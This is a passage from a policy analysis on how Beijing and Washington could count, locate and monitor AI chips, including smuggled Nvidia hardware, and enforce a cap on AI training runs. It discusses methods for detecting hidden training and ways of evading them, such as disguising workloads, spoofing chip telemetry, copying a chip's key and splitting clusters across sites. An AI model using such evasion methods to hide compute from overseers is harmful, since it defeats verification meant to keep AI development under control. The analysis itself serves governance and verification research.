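The survey's questions about the number of chips and the domestic share are the strongest evidence against the idea that Beijing prefers not to record smuggled chips. But a company could report 1,000 chips, 40 percent of them domestic, without revealing whether the other 600 were legal H20s or smuggled H100s, unless it also had to list the models on the attached form. The questions would suit an agency that wanted the total but preferred not to record smuggling, but also one that only wanted to measure progress towards self-sufficiency.

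The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the list. Officials count chips, but they seem to avoid asking where they came from, or at least have not needed to. Not knowing the chips' origin is a smaller obstacle to limiting AI training than it might appear, since a cap depends on how many chips a company has and how fast they are. It becomes a problem when verifying the count, because officials cannot check a company's answer against import records that describe its servers as something else.

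### What each agency wants

Planners at the NDRC and MIIT have the clearest reason to count smuggled chips, since they have to judge how quickly Chinese chips can replace foreign ones. Decree 834, a State Council regulation of April 2026, gives the government another reason to count them. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun, the decree is meant to protect China's supply chains through information sharing, risk monitoring and continuous tracking of key sectors.

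The armed forces and security services probably care more about supply. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the US Entity List since 2001, so Washington would normally refuse to license chip exports to it. Baptista found that it bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026 for 874,700 yuan. It also signed five contracts that year to rent Nvidia chips, including two seven-month rentals of eight H200s each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A campaign against smuggled chips would hurt buyers like this one first, because they have no legal way to get Nvidia chips. It is not publicly known whether the security services have ever opposed a count.

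Chinese customs officers want importers to declare chips honestly and pay full duty, whether or not the chips left America legally. Provincial governments want investment and don't mind which chips it brings.

These differences could leave a gap in the records that nobody decided to create. The planners can have a total without knowing how the chips arrived, while customs has the importers' names and a county has the building's address. Combining these records takes work, and none of these offices needs the result for its own job. An unintended gap seems at least as likely as a deliberate policy. A senior leader could fix a lack of coordination by ordering the offices to share data, but the same order would meet resistance if the security services were protecting their suppliers.

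### A buyer's choice

If Beijing now ordered every company to register its smuggled chips, a company with a cluster of 1,000 smuggled H200s would have to decide whether to obey. The chips fill 125 servers, worth 750 million yuan (about $105 million) at the October 2026 street price of 6 million yuan per server.

The other numbers are assumptions, chosen to show how the decision works:

- If the company hides the chips, there is a 10 percent chance that officials find them, confiscate them and impose a fine of 500,000 yuan, the maximum under the Statistics Law.
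- If it registers them, there is a 20 percent chance that officials confiscate them anyway, unless there is an amnesty.
- There is also a 5 percent chance that the register leaks and the US imposes sanctions, which would cost the company 3 billion yuan in lost foreign business, cloud access and legal chip orders.

Without an amnesty, registering has an expected cost of 20% × 750 million + 5% × 3 billion, or 300 million yuan. Hiding has an expected cost of 10% × 750.5 million, or about 75 million yuan. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

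| Situation | Expected cost of registering (million yuan) | Expected cost of hiding (million yuan) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 300 | 75 | Hide |
| Amnesty | 150 | 75 | Hide |
| Amnesty, and a 1% chance of a leak and sanctions | 30 | 75 | Register |
| Amnesty, and a 30% chance of discovery | 150 | 225 | Register |
| Amnesty, a 30% chance of discovery, and a 20% chance of sanctions | 600 | 225 | Hide |

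An amnesty is not enough on these numbers, because Beijing can forgive a company but cannot stop Washington from punishing it. With an amnesty, and ignoring the small fine, the company should register only if:

chance of sanctions < chance of discovery × value of the chips ÷ cost of sanctions

The break-even chance of sanctions here is 10% × 750 million ÷ 3 billion, or 2.5 percent. The fine hardly affects this result. To make registering worthwhile at a 5 percent chance of sanctions, Beijing would have to raise the fine to about 750 million yuan, 1,500 times the current maximum. A fine of that size is conceivable, since the CAC fined Didi more than ten times as much.

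Sanctions would hurt some owners much more than others. ByteDance has a large business abroad and would lose far more than 3 billion yuan if the US cut it off. Northwestern Polytechnical is already on the Entity List and has much less to lose, which may be why it posts its purchases online. Larger clusters are also harder to hide. A company can hardly expect to hide a cluster of 20,000 chips from its own government for long, so requiring registration would probably work better on the few largest clusters than on the many medium-sized ones.

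### The price of registering chips late

If MIIT had asked about chip models in 2023, before most of the smuggling and long before the port inspections, owners would have had less to fear from answering. Owners asked now would wonder why the government wants to know. The information has also become harder to recover as traders have resold servers and companies have moved them. The procurement records that Baptista reviewed contain little about where the chips came from or where rented servers are.

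Beijing would probably have to offer owners something in return for reporting smuggled chips, such as an amnesty. The amnesty would need to cover false customs declarations and unpaid import tax as well as possession. Customs officials might object, because companies that had declared their chips honestly and paid the tax would have been better off cheating.

The Commerce Ministry's 2021 blocking rules offer at least a partial model for confidentiality. A Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from trading normally with a third country, and the ministry must keep the report secret if the company asks. A register of smuggled chips could work similarly, with the Commerce Ministry holding the names and giving MIIT only the number of chips in each place. The comparison is imperfect because a company registering smuggled chips would be admitting that someone broke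 a foreign law, rather than complaining about the law's effect on its trade.

Replacement chips may be the most attractive offer. Sharetronic's invoices work out to about $300,000 per server. If Beijing let the company in the example import another 125 H200 servers at that price, the company would pay about 270 million yuan for hardware with a street price of 750 million. It would save 480 million yuan, more than three times the expected cost of a leak shown in the table. Beijing already controls these approvals, and the chips in Hong Kong would be enough to make the offer to many owners.

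The offer would not work for everyone, because buyers on the Entity List could not normally get an American licence for the new chips. The January 2026 licensing rules also require safeguards to keep those buyers from using other companies' H200s remotely. The offer would lose its value if Beijing let the H200s in for everyone and street prices fell.

### How a safety agreement would change the incentives

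Beijing currently loses very little by having no record of smuggled chips. That would change if China promised to limit AI training. If American intelligence then found a large cluster that China had not declared, Beijing would have to admit either that it had cheated or that it did not know what its companies were doing. This risk would give the planners a much stronger case for demanding complete answers and weaken the security services' case for leaving suppliers alone.

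The agreement could make it riskier for owners to register smuggled chips. A foreign verifier who saw an H100 in a Chinese data centre would have good evidence that someone had broken US export controls, and the serial number might lead American investigators to the intermediary who diverted the server. As the last row of the table shows, a 20 percent chance of sanctions would make hiding much cheaper than registering, even if Beijing inspected more often and raised the chance of discovery to 30 percent. Registering would be cheaper only if the chance of sanctions fell below 7.5 percent.

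Chinese law would give companies and officials another reason to refuse. Decree 835, also from April 2026, allows the government to declare that a foreign law reaches improperly into China's affairs. Nobody may then carry out the foreign measure, or help to, without official approval, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026). If Beijing made such a declaration about US chip controls, a company that gave serial numbers to an American verifier might be breaking Chinese law. Decree 834 separately limits how foreign organisations can gather information about supply chains in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), which adds that many of the key terms are still undefined. The decrees do not rule out verification, because Beijing could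 approve disclosures under an agreement it had signed, but companies would wait for explicit permission.

Chinese commentators have objected to much milder demands. When Washington required H200 buyers to prove they had adequate security and would not use the chips for military purposes, experts called the American attitude unacceptable, as 李 and 李 reported in *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and Beijing allowed some imports, which suggests that it can set such objections aside when the benefit is large enough.

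Most directly, Washington could promise to keep anything it learned from verification out of export-control cases. The two governments could also agree to declare only the number and speed of the chips in each large cluster, which would leave out serial numbers and most small buyers. Either way, the US would in effect be forgiving the smuggling of any chips that China declared. In November 2026, members of Congress from both parties were calling for tighter controls and for tracking technology in the chips, so an American president might find it about as hard to make that promise as Beijing would to keep an honest register.

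## Whether Beijing or Washington knows more about its own AI compute

If the two governments agreed to limit AI training, Washington would have to account for its own chips too, but it has no register of them. Work on one began under the executive order of October 2023 and stopped after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The reports Washington asked for in 2024

BIS began with a compulsory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing, or planning to develop, very capable general-purpose models. Major developers and compute providers answered, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

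In September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would have had to describe their training, including any planned for the next six months, and how they protected their models from theft. Anyone with a large enough cluster would have had to report its location and total computing power.

Under the 2023 order, "large enough" meant 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. MIIT's register starts at just under 200 H100s. Washington would have had reports on a handful of sites and missed thousands that MIIT's rules cover. The gap matters less than it seems for limiting frontier training, because a developer would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, however small the cluster.

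BIS never finished the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists it only as a proposal. BIS presumably still has the survey answers, but they are almost three years old and leave out nearly every Blackwell chip.

The legal basis for this was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony to study industries that matter for defence. Congress has to renew these powers from time to time. While they are in force, the president would not need a new law to order another survey to find out where America's AI chips are.

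### Federal and state rules since then

Trump's main order on frontier models, from June 2026, covers access to models but not hardware. It required agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on their hacking abilities rather than their training compute. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

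Congress has not filled the gap. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These disclosures would reveal something about workloads.

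California and New York have gone further. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning, according to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026). A developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, so the public can infer that the model passed the threshold, though not by how much. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed it.

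Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. California requires them to send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whereas China's filing rules exempt internal models. In New York, a large developer must file a statement of its names, addresses and main owners before it may develop a frontier model. According to Gluck's comparison, neither state's law requires a developer to report its chips, its data centres or the length of a training run.

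### What outsiders can count

Washington can learn a lot without a register, because a few large companies own most American AI chips and discuss them publicly. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta report their capital spending every quarter. Some executives also give chip numbers, which a Chinese company with smuggled chips would not do. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, said in January 2024 that Meta would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year.

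As Epoch AI's worldwide count showed, it is much easier to learn from public sources who owns chips than which buildings hold them. Researchers find the buildings by combining satellite images with local permits and company announcements. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment visible on and around a data centre gives a rough upper limit on the chips' power. A site that can cool 100 megawatts of equipment could hold about 80,000 H100s or 57,000 B300s, and researchers need a company announcement or a delivery date to tell which.

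American permits are often public, and outsiders check them. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial images of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15. But thousands of local offices hold these records, and utilities often sign confidentiality agreements with data centre companies. Washington also has no state-owned grid company it could ask for meter readings.

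OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major models before release. Outside evaluators who work closely with a developer may learn how much compute a model took, but their job is to test what the model can do, so their reports are a poor source on how many chips the developer has.

### Which government knows more

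| Kind of knowledge | Beijing's sources | Washington's sources | Who probably knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | An official total that may leave out smuggled chips | Company accounts and chip sales, but no official total | Washington |
| Location | MIIT's register, energy reviews and grid meters | Local permits, utility records and private inventories | Beijing |
| Owner | Surveys and permits, which smuggled chips can escape | Company accounts and sellers' records | Washington |
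| User | Identity checks and cloud contracts | Cloud companies' bills, usually with a subpoena | Beijing, for chips in China |
| Workload | Energy inspection forms and model filings | State reports and model evaluations | Neither |

Both governments can compel companies to answer questions, as BIS did in its 2024 survey, but Beijing has kept asking and Washington has stopped. This matters more than the difference in their formal powers, though Beijing's power to compel answers is commonly given as the reason it sees more. That explanation is most convincing for the location and users of compute, where the information already exists and an official only has to ask for it. Chinese police, for example, can get a cloud customer's contract quickly, while an American company can fight a subpoena in court.

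Washington knows more than Beijing does about the total size and ownership of its own AI compute, because its companies have less to hide. By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the compute in China, and their owners may not want to declare them. American companies have no need to smuggle Nvidia chips. They do have trade secrets, and Google and Amazon also use chips of their own design that don't appear in Nvidia's sales, but they would have little reason to lie to their own government about how many chips they have.

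Washington's advantage is larger for chips abroad. Exporters that use the November 2026 rule's exemption for American-owned recipients must report the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS will therefore receive records of the chips many American companies have abroad, and Beijing has no known equivalent.

Beijing and Washington are about equally ignorant of what their countries' AI compute is being used for. U.S. state officials may learn that a model exceeded 10^26 operations when the developer releases it, and the CAC may be able to estimate a model's training compute from a filing. Neither government routinely learns about a large training run while it is under way.

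### What Washington knows about compute inside China

Washington also collects information on chips in China, and its sources are best for chips that Nvidia sold legally. In February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told a House committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

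Licence applications are a less reliable guide to who will use the chips. The Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund, according to Mills.

When chips are smuggled, the seller's records often end with the first buyer. Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Nvidia had cut off Megaspeed in 2025, but Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). At the average price of Megaspeed's imports, that would be about 23,000 chips. If Megaspeed bought them from other companies, Nvidia's customer list would not have shown those purchases.

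Nvidia's on-site checks can reveal missing chips, as they apparently did at Megaspeed, but cannot trace them into China. Megaspeed's outside lawyers will lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). US officials have reportedly also found gaps in how Nvidia screens customers (Dent, *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, October 2026).

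BIS has other sources, including trade data, intelligence reports, industry tips and companies' reports of their own violations. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), said that these methods catch smugglers but don't reveal the total amount of smuggling, because nobody can tell whether 50 or 90 percent of it is hidden. The true total would be twice the known cases if half is hidden, and ten times the known cases if 90 percent is.

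Limited funding is part of the problem. CNAS put BIS's whole budget at $191 million in 2025, including about $55 million for export enforcement. It estimated that smugglers made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. CNAS recommended that BIS require a notification whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad, which would extend the records beyond the first buyer. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

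American estimates of Chinese-made chips may be even weaker, whereas Beijing could ask Huawei directly for its production figures. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI's later median estimate for the same year is 800,000. The two figures may count different things, since Huawei also had a stock of processors made by TSMC, but a fourfold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

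Intelligence can be very specific about a single target. The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells named both the chip type and the region, and fingerprints in V4's weights later supported the claim about the chip type. But one good report about a famous company is weak evidence of how much Washington knows about AI compute in the rest of China.

American investigators often know who first bought a smuggled chip and sometimes the route it took, while Chinese officials are better placed to find the building where it ended up. Dorsey's claim about America's advanced chips, that "we have no idea where they go", is therefore too strong (*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, 2026). Each government has a reason not to share what it knows with the other.

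### Chips that report their location

Some American lawmakers want the chips themselves to supply the missing half. In the leading method, a trusted server sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. The signal cannot travel faster than light, which moves about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

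If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds over fibre, it is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip. A smuggler can't speed up the signal, but could disconnect the chip, or copy its secret key and have another machine in Johor answer for it.

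CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) compares timed signals with inspections in person, by video and by mail, with inventory software and with other ways of locating a chip. Only timed signals and physical inspections met CSET's standards for accuracy and security. In simulations of more than 10 million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. But CSET warns that timed signals have significant shortcomings, and recommends sending inspectors to follow up suspicious readings.

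The Chip Security Act would require a check of this kind for exported chips. Eight House members introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose timed signals, inspections or written assurances from companies.

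Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. The criticism is fair, because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly had time to fill a warehouse with dummy servers. Washington would also learn nothing new from the bill about chips in the United States, and probably little about those already in China.

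The act was not yet law in early December 2026. In July its supporters expected the Senate to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating over the chip measures in November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

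The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

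### The H20 backdoor dispute

Beijing objected before any of this became law. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden ways for an outsider to reach or control the chip. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer published an article arguing that they never should.

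The CAC published no technical evidence for its accusation. The summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, and shortly before Chinese regulators began warning companies against buying it. The accusation would have been useful to an agency that wanted to help Huawei, even if the agency didn't believe it.

The worry about future chips is more reasonable. A timed signal would let a server under American control estimate roughly where a chip is, though it need not reveal what the chip is computing. Hackers might also be able to exploit any channel the chip has to respond to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument from the American side.

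If the act passes, the H200s that Nvidia sells to China might have to carry a tracker, and Beijing may refuse them. If it did, Chinese developers would have to rely more on Huawei's chips and on smuggled ones that don't respond to tracking signals. Washington would then know less about China's compute than it now learns from Nvidia's sales records.

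## What enforcing a limit on AI training would require

An agreement between China and the United States could limit how many chips a company holds, how much compute it uses for one training run, or what kind of work it does on large clusters.

| Limit on | Example | What officials would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | No company may hold hardware faster than 10^19 operations a second | The number, model and owner of the chips, including those of affiliates |
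| Compute per run | No training run may exceed 10^26 operations | Which chips worked on the same model, for how long and how efficiently |
| Kind of work | Large clusters may run finished models but not train new ones | What each large cluster is doing |

If all training were banned, officials would not need to add up operations. But *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that an agreement should permit some training, such as small runs or narrow, safe ones. Officials would then have to check that each job was one they had approved.

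### A company with 20,000 smuggled chips

Suppose a Chinese developer owns 20,000 smuggled B300s and keeps them in three leased halls in one county, with fast fibre between them. It also rents 10,000 B300s in Malaysia. It trains a model for 90 days on the chips in China:

20,000 chips × 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second × 35% × 90 days ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The speed comes from the server seller Exxact, which lists 36 PFLOPS at 16-bit precision for eight chips, or 4.5 per chip. The calculation uses half of that because Nvidia's advertised speeds usually include multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The 35 percent is roughly what DeepSeek achieved with V3.

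According to NVIDIA, an eight-chip B300 server uses 14.5 kilowatts, so the 2,500 servers would draw about 36 megawatts. Allowing 16 percent more for cooling and networking gives 42 megawatts, or 14 per hall. Allowing 30 percent would give 47 megawatts.

The efficiency matters more than the power. If the chips ran at 25 percent of their rated speed, which is possible for a run spread over three halls, the total would be only 0.9 × 10^26. An official who had counted every chip and timed the run exactly still couldn't be sure that it had exceeded 10^26.

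At 35 percent, the run would pass 10^26 operations on day 74. If the machines in Malaysia worked on the same model at the same rate, it would pass that total around day 49. But an official who checked the sites separately would find none over the limit, because in 90 days each hall would contribute about 4 × 10^25 operations and the Malaysian machines about 6 × 10^25.

Published proposals set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list four with numerical limits. Two would prohibit this run, because they ban training above 10^24 or 10^25 operations. The other two would require a licence for it and ban only runs above 10^27. Those two also limit the speed of hardware, one at 10^19 operations a second and the other at 10^20. The company's chips in China have a combined speed of 4.5 × 10^19, so they would exceed only the lower limit.

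### Who would notice, and when

| Office or company | When it might notice | What it would probably not know |
|---|---|---|
| Customs | At the port, if an officer opened a server | Where the servers went |
| Landlords | When they leased out the halls | Where the chips came from and what they are computing |
| Grid company | Within days of the servers starting | What kind of servers they are |
| MIIT | Quickly if the halls report automatically, otherwise at the next survey | Which jobs are training |
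| Energy inspectors | At the next yearly inspection | The tenant's name |
| Bank or tax office | When the company first pays for the Malaysian machines | How many chips it rents |
| CAC | After the run, if the company files the model | Which chips trained it |

An official would have 73 days to stop the run before it passed 10^26 operations. Information from the landlords, the grid company and any automatic reports to MIIT could arrive in time. A yearly survey would have a good chance of finding the chips eventually, but only about a one in four chance of taking place during the run.

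The grid company would see an extra 14 megawatts at each hall. But *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) finds that training looks like a steady industrial load in hourly data, and that inference needs a comparable amount of power. The three halls would therefore look to the grid company like ordinary busy data centres.

Satellite images would add little for the same reason. The halls are large enough to find, but officials already know they are data centres.

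If the company had signed the leases through different affiliates, officials might not realise that the halls had the same tenant. They would also have trouble learning whether the Malaysian machines were working on the same model. The company's managers could answer both questions, but might lie.

### Combining weak signals

Several unreliable records can be much better than one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that four local records, such as a survey answer and an energy report, each have a 30 percent chance of exposing the cluster during the run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76 percent.

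This calculation is misleading if one county official handles all four records. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the official ignores every warning to protect the investment, and that otherwise each record has a 60 percent chance of exposing the cluster. Each record still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of discovery is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^4), or 49 percent.

| Records available | Chance of discovery |
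|---|---|
| Four independent records | 76% |
| Four records, all handled by one official | 49% |
| Five records, all handled by one official | 49% |
| Four handled by one official, plus one from the grid company | 64% |

A fifth record from the same county official adds less than one percentage point. A record from the state grid company adds 15 points because the county official cannot suppress it, even though it also has only a 30 percent chance of working.

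The same problem arises in Malaysia. The cloud company there holds the rental contract, the bills and some of the job logs. It could falsify all of them to hide its customer, so they should count as roughly one source. A Chinese bank's record of the payments would be a second source.

The company would run a greater risk of discovery if it put its halls in three different counties. If each county's officials had a 49 percent chance of discovering the hall there and acted independently, the chance that at least one hall would be discovered would be 87 percent. Investigators could then search for the tenant's other leases.

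### Telling training from other work

Counting the B300s would be enough to enforce a limit on chips held, but enforcing the other two limits would require knowing what the chips are doing.

Researchers have tested several ways to detect violations, usually for a harder problem than Beijing's. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for methods that would work even against a government determined to hide a violation. Beijing would be checking its own companies, so it could send inspectors without warning and order managers to hand over their logs.

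The simplest method uses readings that Nvidia's chips already produce, such as power, temperature and how busy the chip is. Rahman and Tajdari used them to distinguish training from other work on nine chip models (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Their software was right 98.2 percent of the time, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs. A cloud company could use this method to check on its customers. But the developer in the example owns its servers, so it could send officials false readings unless the chips had tamper-proof reporting.

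An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and identified the type of work it was doing with 97 percent accuracy. Disguising the training made it 28 to 69 percent slower.

Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current an H200 chip drew during permitted work, then looked for departures from that recording. This method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But if the company secretly trains a model while inspectors make that first recording, the monitor can miss later training and give no sign that it has failed. Both studies used a single chip, but each hall in the example has more than 6,000.

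A power meter for the whole building would be more practical. About once a second, the chips in a large training run calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

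The best disguise tested often worked for five minutes, but a day of observation exposed at least 87 percent of the runs that used it. In small-scale tests, it also required 93 to 267 percent more compute for the same result, which would lengthen the 90-day run to between 174 and 330 days. The detection method's main weaknesses are that nobody has tried it on a real data centre of this kind and that other machines with a similar rhythm would trigger false alarms. Beijing would also need to install faster meters, since hourly readings don't show the rhythm.

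### Measuring the size of a run

Detecting training is easier than measuring how much of it a company has done. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A company could do its declared work with as little energy as possible and use the energy it saved for hidden work.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements from A100s to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could miss. They expressed it as a share of what the machines could do at full speed in the declared number format. The table applies these shares to the 20,000 B300s, which could do 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full speed. This assumes that the shares are the same for B300s, which nobody has tested.

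| Situation | Share of capacity | Hidden operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, upper bound | 1.16 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Power meter alone, with a schedule designed to evade it | At least 0.41 | At least 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Power meter and the strictest extra checks | 0.059 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

With a meter alone, officials could miss a training run larger than the limit of 10^26 operations. Extra checks, such as re-running some of the declared work, reduce the uncertainty to about a fifth of the limit. Beijing could allow for that by acting once a company had declared 8 × 10^25 operations.

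Another approach is to make the company account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a developer proves what all its jobs were and shows that together they add up to its data centres' full capacity, leaving none for a secret training run. Officials would first have to find all the developer's data centres, because this method can't detect training in one that the developer hasn't declared.

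Network equipment could provide further evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre, which would make it harder to smuggle out a secretly trained model but would not directly prevent the training. In the example, the connections between the halls might reveal more, because three halls working on one model would have to exchange a lot of data throughout the run.

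According to Baker and colleagues, chips that securely log their own work might eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but the approach has unsolved technical problems and countries might have to replace older chips. It would work especially poorly for smuggled B300s, because Beijing would have to trust security features designed by an American company.

Baker and colleagues expect that companies could get around the hardware and network methods until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work. A training run on 20,000 chips needs engineers and technicians, and Beijing could offer a reward to anyone who reported such a run.

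### Making the company stop

Once officials know where the halls are, the most direct way to stop the run is to cut the halls' electricity. In a Shanghai trial led by the local grid company, 16 data-centre operators, including Alibaba and China Telecom, cut their peak load by 97.8 megawatts within two hours, according to Li (2026), in *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first*. That is more than twice what the three halls use.

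However, the operators cooperated, and they cut their grid use partly by switching to diesel generators and moving jobs to other regions. A fall in grid power therefore doesn't prove that the computing has stopped. If the grid company disconnected the halls, backup generators might keep the run going for a while, and the landlord's other customers could also be affected. Officials would do better to have the landlord switch off the servers while an inspector watched.

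The landlord would probably agree, because it holds a telecom licence that the government could withdraw. Withdrawing the licence over one tenant would be clumsy, but the threat might be enough.

Withholding new chips would not stop the run, but the company might value future supplies enough to obey an order now.

Beijing can't cut the power to chips in Malaysia, so it would have to pressure the founders of the companies using them, as it did with Manus. The NDRC summoned Manus's two founders from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing, questioned them, and then barred them from leaving China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that the later order against Meta's purchase of Manus was a single sentence with no explanation. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which made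 it less important where Manus was legally based.

That process took four months, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*, and the run in the example would have finished by then. Officials could simply phone the founders and tell them to stop, but they would still need proof that the run had stopped.

### A one-time stop and a standing cap

Beijing would need much less information to halt all large training runs once than to limit them permanently. For a one-time stop, it could order every cluster above a certain size to shut down and send inspectors to confirm that the machines were off. In the example, officials would need the addresses of three halls and the founders' phone numbers. The inspectors wouldn't need to know who was using the chips, how the chips had entered China or what they had been computing.

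A complete shutdown would also stop the chatbots and other services that run on the same machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore describes switching chips off as suitable for emergencies or transitions. If Beijing let the services continue, inspectors would again have to distinguish training from inference.

Enforcing a standing cap on compute per training run would require officials to meter computing use. Every month, they would have to establish that the three halls and the Malaysian machines served one developer, add up the chip-hours, estimate how efficiently the chips ran, and decide which jobs belonged to the same model. They would have to do this for every large developer, including any that used affiliates to hide its machines.

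Companies would also have time to adapt. If the developer moved its chips from three halls to six, each would use about 7 megawatts, below the size that satellites reliably detect. This would help hide the chips mainly if the new sites did not already look like data centres. Training across more sites is currently less efficient because the connections between them are slower, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that better methods may reduce this disadvantage. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, which would force governments to lower the cap and monitor more sites.

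China's ban on Bitcoin mining is a useful precedent, because miners also run large numbers of power-hungry machines. After the 2021 ban, China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining fell to zero, but it had recovered to 14 percent by the end of October 2025, according to China Economic Review's *Bitcoin mining rebounds in China despite ban*. Cambridge researchers doubted that mining had ever stopped and estimated China's share at 21 percent in December 2021, as Morris (2022) reported in *Despite ban, Bitcoin mining continues in China*.

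Large training runs should be easier to suppress than cryptocurrency mining, because miners can work at small, separate sites while a frontier developer has to connect thousands of chips. But a mining ban is simpler to enforce than a cap on training, since inspectors can treat any mining as a violation. Miners returned partly because some provinces had cheap electricity and a data centre boom, and a developer trying to hide chips might choose the same provinces.

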